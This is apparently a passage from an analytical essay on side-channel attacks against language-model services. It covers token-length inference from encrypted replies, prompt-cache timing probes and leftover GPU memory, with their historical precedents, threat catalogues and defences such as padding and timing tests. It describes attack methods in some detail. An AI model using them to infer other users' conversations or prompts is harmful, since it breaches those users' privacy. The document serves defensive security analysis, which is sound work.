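The closest precedent for reading chatbot replies from token lengths is an attack on internet phone calls. Call software compresses speech into packets, usually one every 20 milliseconds, and some formats use more bits for some sounds than for others. Speex, an open-source format, generally uses more bits for vowels than for sounds like "f" or "s". The standard encryption for these calls doesn't change a packet's length, so the sizes of the encrypted packets still vary with the sounds being spoken.

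*Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic* used this in 2007 to work out which language people were speaking. A year later, Wright, Ballard and colleagues, in *Spot me if you can*, searched encrypted calls for chosen phrases:

1. They looked up the phrase in a pronunciation dictionary. "The bike", for example, has five sounds.
2. They replaced each sound with a sequence of packet sizes that it typically produces.
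3. They repeated this many times and trained a statistical model on the results. The type of model came from biology, where researchers use it to find related proteins.
4. They looked for stretches of the call that matched the model.

The attacker didn't need a recording of the speaker, or of anyone saying the phrase. Accuracy averaged 50% and was above 90% for some phrases. According to Computerworld, the researchers suggested padding as a defence and noted that the default encryption for secure calls didn't specify any.

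Weiss and colleagues' attack on chatbots works in much the same way, with tokens in place of sounds, and Cloudflare and OpenAI responded with padding. But Wright and colleagues had to choose a phrase in advance, while the 2024 attack produced text the attacker hadn't thought of. That required a language model that could pick likely words, and nothing comparable existed in 2008. The leak was therefore much more predictable than its severity.

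### Web pages, compression and shared storage

By 2002, researchers could identify web pages from the sizes of encrypted transfers, a technique known as website fingerprinting. An attacker visits many pages, records their traffic and looks for the same patterns in someone else's connection. *Whisper Leak* uses the same approach to identify the topic of a chatbot conversation. This is harder because a chatbot words its answer differently each time.

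Cloudflare names other forerunners in its post on token lengths, including CRIME (2012) and BREACH (2013). Both exploit compression, which shortens a message by replacing repeated text with a brief reference to its first occurrence. Suppose an encrypted web request contains the secret "session=7f3a", and an attacker can make the victim's browser add text to the request. Adding "session=7" repeats one more character of the secret than adding "session=4" does, so the encrypted message may be a byte shorter. The attacker then keeps the 7 and guesses the next character. CRIME recovered login cookies this way, and BREACH recovered secrets from web pages.

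Attacks on prompt caches also test a guess against hidden text and look for a saving when it matches. Deduplication is an even closer precedent. A storage service keeps one copy of a file that several customers have uploaded. If a customer's software skips the upload because the service already has the file, the customer learns that someone else stored it. Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg (2010), in *Side Channels in Cloud Services*, warned that sharing copies between customers had serious privacy implications. *Security and Deduplication in the Cloud*, the abstract of a talk on the same research, adds that an attacker could retrieve a file they only partly knew. For example, someone with an employer's standard contract could fill in one salary after another and see which version the service already had.

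Zheng and colleagues' attack on a medical form, 14 years later, has the same structure. *Side channels in deduplication* (Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) credits the 2010 paper with showing that the leak is inherent when customers share copies and their own software skips the upload. Anyone who knew this research would have had good reason to worry about a plan to share prompt caches between customers.

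### Encryption keys and leftover memory

Several groups showed in 2005 that a program could recover another program's encryption key by monitoring the processor cache. Fast versions of the AES cipher looked up values in tables, at positions that depended on the key. An attacker who learned which parts of a table the cipher had read could narrow down the key. The attack on local chatbots in *I Know What You Said* applies the same idea to an embedding table, where the token determines the position. It uses Flush+Reload, a technique that researchers introduced for stealing keys.

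The other leaks have precedents at least as old. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that the time an encryption operation takes can reveal its key. In 2009, researchers showed that one customer of a cloud service could detect another's activity on the same machine. As for LeftoverLocals, the US Defense Department's 1985 security criteria already required many systems to ensure that reused storage held no data from its previous user.

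### How long each leak took to surface

The table compares the year each feature came into wide use with the year researchers published the leak. The starting years are approximate, because companies rarely announce when they switch on a feature like speculative decoding.

| Feature | In wide use | Leak published | Gap | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming, one token per message | 2022 | 2024 | 2 years | Phrases in encrypted calls, 2008 |
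| Streaming, including tokens in groups | 2022 | 2025 (topics) | 3 years | Website fingerprinting, 2002 |
| Prefix caching | 2024 | 2024 | Under a year | Deduplicated storage, 2010 |
| Speculative decoding | 2023 | 2024 | About a year | Timing of encryption, 1996 |
| Model files mapped into shared memory | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years | Cache attacks on keys, 2005 |
| Neural networks on standard maths libraries | About 2014 | 2018 | About 4 years | Cache attacks on keys, 2005 |
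| GPU partitions (MIG) | 2020 | 2023 (covert channel), 2026 (cache) | 3 and 6 years | Leaks between cloud customers, 2009 |
| GPU local memory | 2007 | 2014 (Nvidia), 2024 (AMD, Apple and others) | 7 and 17 years | Rules on clearing storage, 1985 |

Researchers found the leaks in language-model services within about three years of the feature's arrival, and sometimes within months. Attackers may have found some of them earlier, since they would have had no reason to publish. In every row, the precedent was public at least nine years before the feature became common, so designers could have known about it.

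The history of GPUs partly explains the long wait over GPU memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf write that GPUs developed around graphics, where speed was critical and earlier security flaws had few serious consequences. The hardware changed quickly and the specifications stayed vague. For example, Nvidia's documentation of its chips' instructions consists of a few short tables, while the equivalent for ordinary processors fills volumes.

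### Where designers did see it coming

Some engineers anticipated these problems. The IETF built optional padding into TLS, the designers of WebGPU protected local memory from web pages, and OpenAI and Anthropic already kept each organisation's chat cache separate when Gu and colleagues tested them.

The same examples show that knowing about a leak in one part of a system often didn't lead to a fix in the part where it mattered. OpenAI still shared its embedding model's cache between all customers, so it may have separated the chat caches for some other reason, such as billing. The companies that built chatbots on TLS mostly left its padding off.

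### Was the class predictable, or the cases?

The whole class of leaks was arguably predictable. If a system works faster on some private data than on other data, anyone who can see the difference learns something about the data. Prefix caching and speculative decoding save time in ways that depend on the text, so both had to leak wherever an outsider could time the result. Sun and Xiao prove a precise version of this for shared caches.

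A rule based only on speed is slightly too narrow. Token lengths leaked because services streamed text piece by piece, which they did more to suit readers than for efficiency. A better rule would cover anything an outsider can observe that varies with private data, including message sizes and leftover memory.

The opposing view is that the rule predicts too many leaks to be useful. The timing of almost every part of a computer varies, and most of that variation reveals nothing an attacker would want. The spy program that timed another GPU's use of main memory worked in some setups and failed in others, but the rule would have flagged every setup equally.

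The specific leaks also came from combinations of choices that were reasonable separately. Wright and colleagues trace the leak in phone calls to a compression method that varies packet sizes and an encryption method that preserves them, neither of which would have caused the leak alone. PAGE404 involved a GPU partition, a set of counters and a driver that moved memory automatically, and it took reverse engineering to discover how these affected each other. Bar Or says in the podcast that an attack exploiting corrupted memory always involves a programming error, but a side channel may not come from any single mistake.

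Each position is right about some of the leaks. The combination behind the token-length leak seems foreseeable, because Wright and colleagues had published nearly the same one in 2008, along with the fix. The leak from sharing a prompt cache between strangers also seems foreseeable, given what was known about storage. For the GH200's counters, a general warning that shared hardware can leak would have been correct but wouldn't have shown anyone where to look. Attacks like *Whisper Leak* fall in between, because the signal was obvious but only an experiment could show that grouping four tokens together barely helped.

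### What the threat catalogues covered

Security teams often start from published lists of known attacks, so they may not check for a leak that isn't listed. One of the best-known lists for AI is ATLAS, maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. A November 2024 copy has entries for prompt injection, poisoned training data and stolen models, but no technique for side channels. The nearest entries are very general. One covers details of the model that using an AI product may reveal "in logs or metadata", and another covers prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive information. By that date, Weiss and colleagues had shown how to read encrypted replies, and Song and colleagues had shown how to probe shared caches.

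ATLAS grew considerably over the following year. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques and introduced a grade for the evidence behind each one. The lowest grade, "Feasible", covers techniques that have worked only in research, so a lack of real-world attacks doesn't justify leaving side channels out.

However, the MITRE entries where a reader would expect to find side channels have stayed narrow. In its newer wording, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers leaks of training data and theft of the model, which *Extract AI Model* defines as asking a model many questions and training a copy on the answers. Neither entry mentions timing, packet sizes or physical emissions. A lack of expertise doesn't explain the gap, since Adiletta, who co-wrote the cache attack in *Spill The Beans*, works at MITRE. Attention has mostly gone to other threats. The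 initial scenarios in MITRE's work on simulating attacks against AI systems included prompt injection against company chatbots (MITRE, 2026).

Other catalogues did include side channels, but mainly as a way to steal a model. The Top 10 for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, warns in one sentence that attackers could use side channels to obtain a model's weights and architecture. That sentence appears under model theft in the 2023 edition and under excessive use of resources in the 2025 edition. NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists side channels among several routes to extracting a model and cites an attack that used electromagnetic emissions. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights includes side channels among 38 ways to steal weights, and its description of them covers leaked emissions.

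These lists therefore recognised side channels but linked them to the wrong asset, at least for most of the attacks published since 2024. A company that followed them would have thought about shielding hardware and guarding its weights, but would have had little reason to check whether its chatbot sent one token per packet. The emphasis reflects the research of the time. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), for instance, classified many physical attacks on neural networks and focused on extracting models.

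AATMF, a smaller independent catalogue, has separate entries for the newer side-channel attacks, with defences such as padding packets to a uniform size and giving each customer their own KV cache. Some of its advice is already doubtful. It rates a fixed time to first token as highly effective, but Sun and Xiao showed that an attacker can detect a cache hit from how long a different request waits. It also rates padding replies to a fixed length as highly effective in one entry and moderately effective in the other.

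The two views of foreseeability suggest different precautions. Someone who thinks the class was predictable would list signals instead of attacks. For each thing an outsider can observe, such as message size, message timing or total reply time, they would ask which private data affects it and who can see it. This would have exposed the token-length leak before anyone wrote an attack. Someone who thinks the cases were unpredictable would rely less on lists and test the finished system, then test it again after each change. Retesting makes sense because services keep changing. A change probably ended Carlini and Nasr's attack on GPT-3.5, and another could just as easily create a leak.

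### Searching for leaks systematically

Cryptographers responded to their own side channels with rules for *constant-time* code. The running time of such code may vary, but secret data must not affect it. In practice, secrets never decide which branch a program takes or which memory address it reads, and they never go into an instruction whose speed depends on its input.

Bar Or uses password checks to explain this. The natural way to compare two passwords is character by character, stopping at the first mismatch. The code gives the right answer, but a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. If the password is eight lower-case letters, an attacker who can measure that difference needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of 26⁸, or about 209 billion. A constant-time version always checks all eight characters.

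The rules for constant-time code transfer well to small, self-contained steps, such as Hornetz and colleagues' tokenizer, but badly to features designed to do less work on some inputs. Constant-time speculative decoding would have to take as long on easy text as on hard text, so there would be no point in using it. To make reply times constant, a service would have to make every reply take as long as the longest one it allows.

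Developers can also look for leaks automatically by running a system many times on two sets of inputs that differ only in the secret, then checking whether an observable signal differs. A common choice for timings is Welch's t-test, which computes

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average times for the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. Cryptographic engineers often treat a value beyond 4.5 in either direction as evidence of a leak.

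Addagada's cache hits were about 117 milliseconds faster than misses. If the standard deviation were 20 milliseconds, 100 runs of each would give t ≈ 41 and clearly detect the difference. If the difference were only 1 millisecond, the same test would give t ≈ 0.35 and miss it. Reaching t = 4.5 would take roughly 16,000 runs of each. A test that detects no leak therefore shows only that any leak is too small to detect with that number of runs.

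Gu and colleagues' audit of prompt caches was a test of this type but used a different statistic. Ordinary customers can now use this method. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026) describes a small tool that checks whether a provider's cache leaks between accounts, and calls the leak a known type of attack. According to the post, cache hits can be 10 to 40 times faster than misses.

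Automated tests still depend on someone choosing the right signal. A test that timed only the probe, for example, would have missed Sun and Xiao's attack. A list of signals helps the tester choose what to measure.

### Has anyone used these leaks?

No one is publicly known to have used one of these leaks against AI users outside research. Cloudflare saw no malicious use of the token-length attack, and the papers describe experiments on the researchers' own conversations, accounts and machines.

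The closest recent example from a live commercial system was also a demonstration. Jungco (2026) reports in *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* that researchers extracted a login token from a program on Cloudflare's servers using a second program on the same hardware. They exploited the way processors guess which instructions come next and run them early, which can leave traces in the cache. The researchers controlled both programs and planted the token. The leak ran at up to 12 bits a second, so a 200-character token of 8-bit characters would take a little over two minutes at full speed. Cloudflare says it has since blocked the technique. The result shows that noise in a real cloud service doesn't always prevent this kind of attack, although the target wasn't an AI model.

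The lack of known cases is more reassuring for some attacks than for others. We can infer very little from it about attacks in which a network observer only copies packets, because these leave nothing for the user or the AI company to notice. Schneier's February 2026 blog post, *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, collected three of the network attacks, and a commenter, Clive Robinson, pointed out that defenders can only see devices up to the edge of their own network. Bar Or similarly says that users would have "no way" to know.

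An observer can also record traffic now and analyse it later, as Bar Or notes. Padding that a company added in 2025 does not protect conversations recorded in 2023. But the attacker would also need training examples from the same chatbot at about the same time, and may be unable to collect them once the company has retired the model. To be sure of having them, the attacker would have had to collect them around the time of the recording.

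Attacks on the same machine are almost as hard to detect. As Sorensen and Khlaaf point out, nothing logs a program's reads of leftover GPU memory. Cache attacks also leave no record of what the attacker read, although they may show up as processor load.

Attacks on prompt caches are different because the attacker has to send requests. Recovering a long prompt takes thousands of them, most asking for a single token of output. AATMF suggests looking for this pattern of many requests with little useful output. Providers normally log requests for billing, so a large attack should leave evidence in the logs. A single request to check whether one text is in the cache would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

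Attackers may also have had little reason to use side channels when a stolen password or malicious software would give them the exact text. The network attacks make most sense for an organisation, such as an intelligence agency, that already collects traffic on a large scale and wants to sort people by topic. Such an organisation would be unlikely to publicise the attacks it had carried out.
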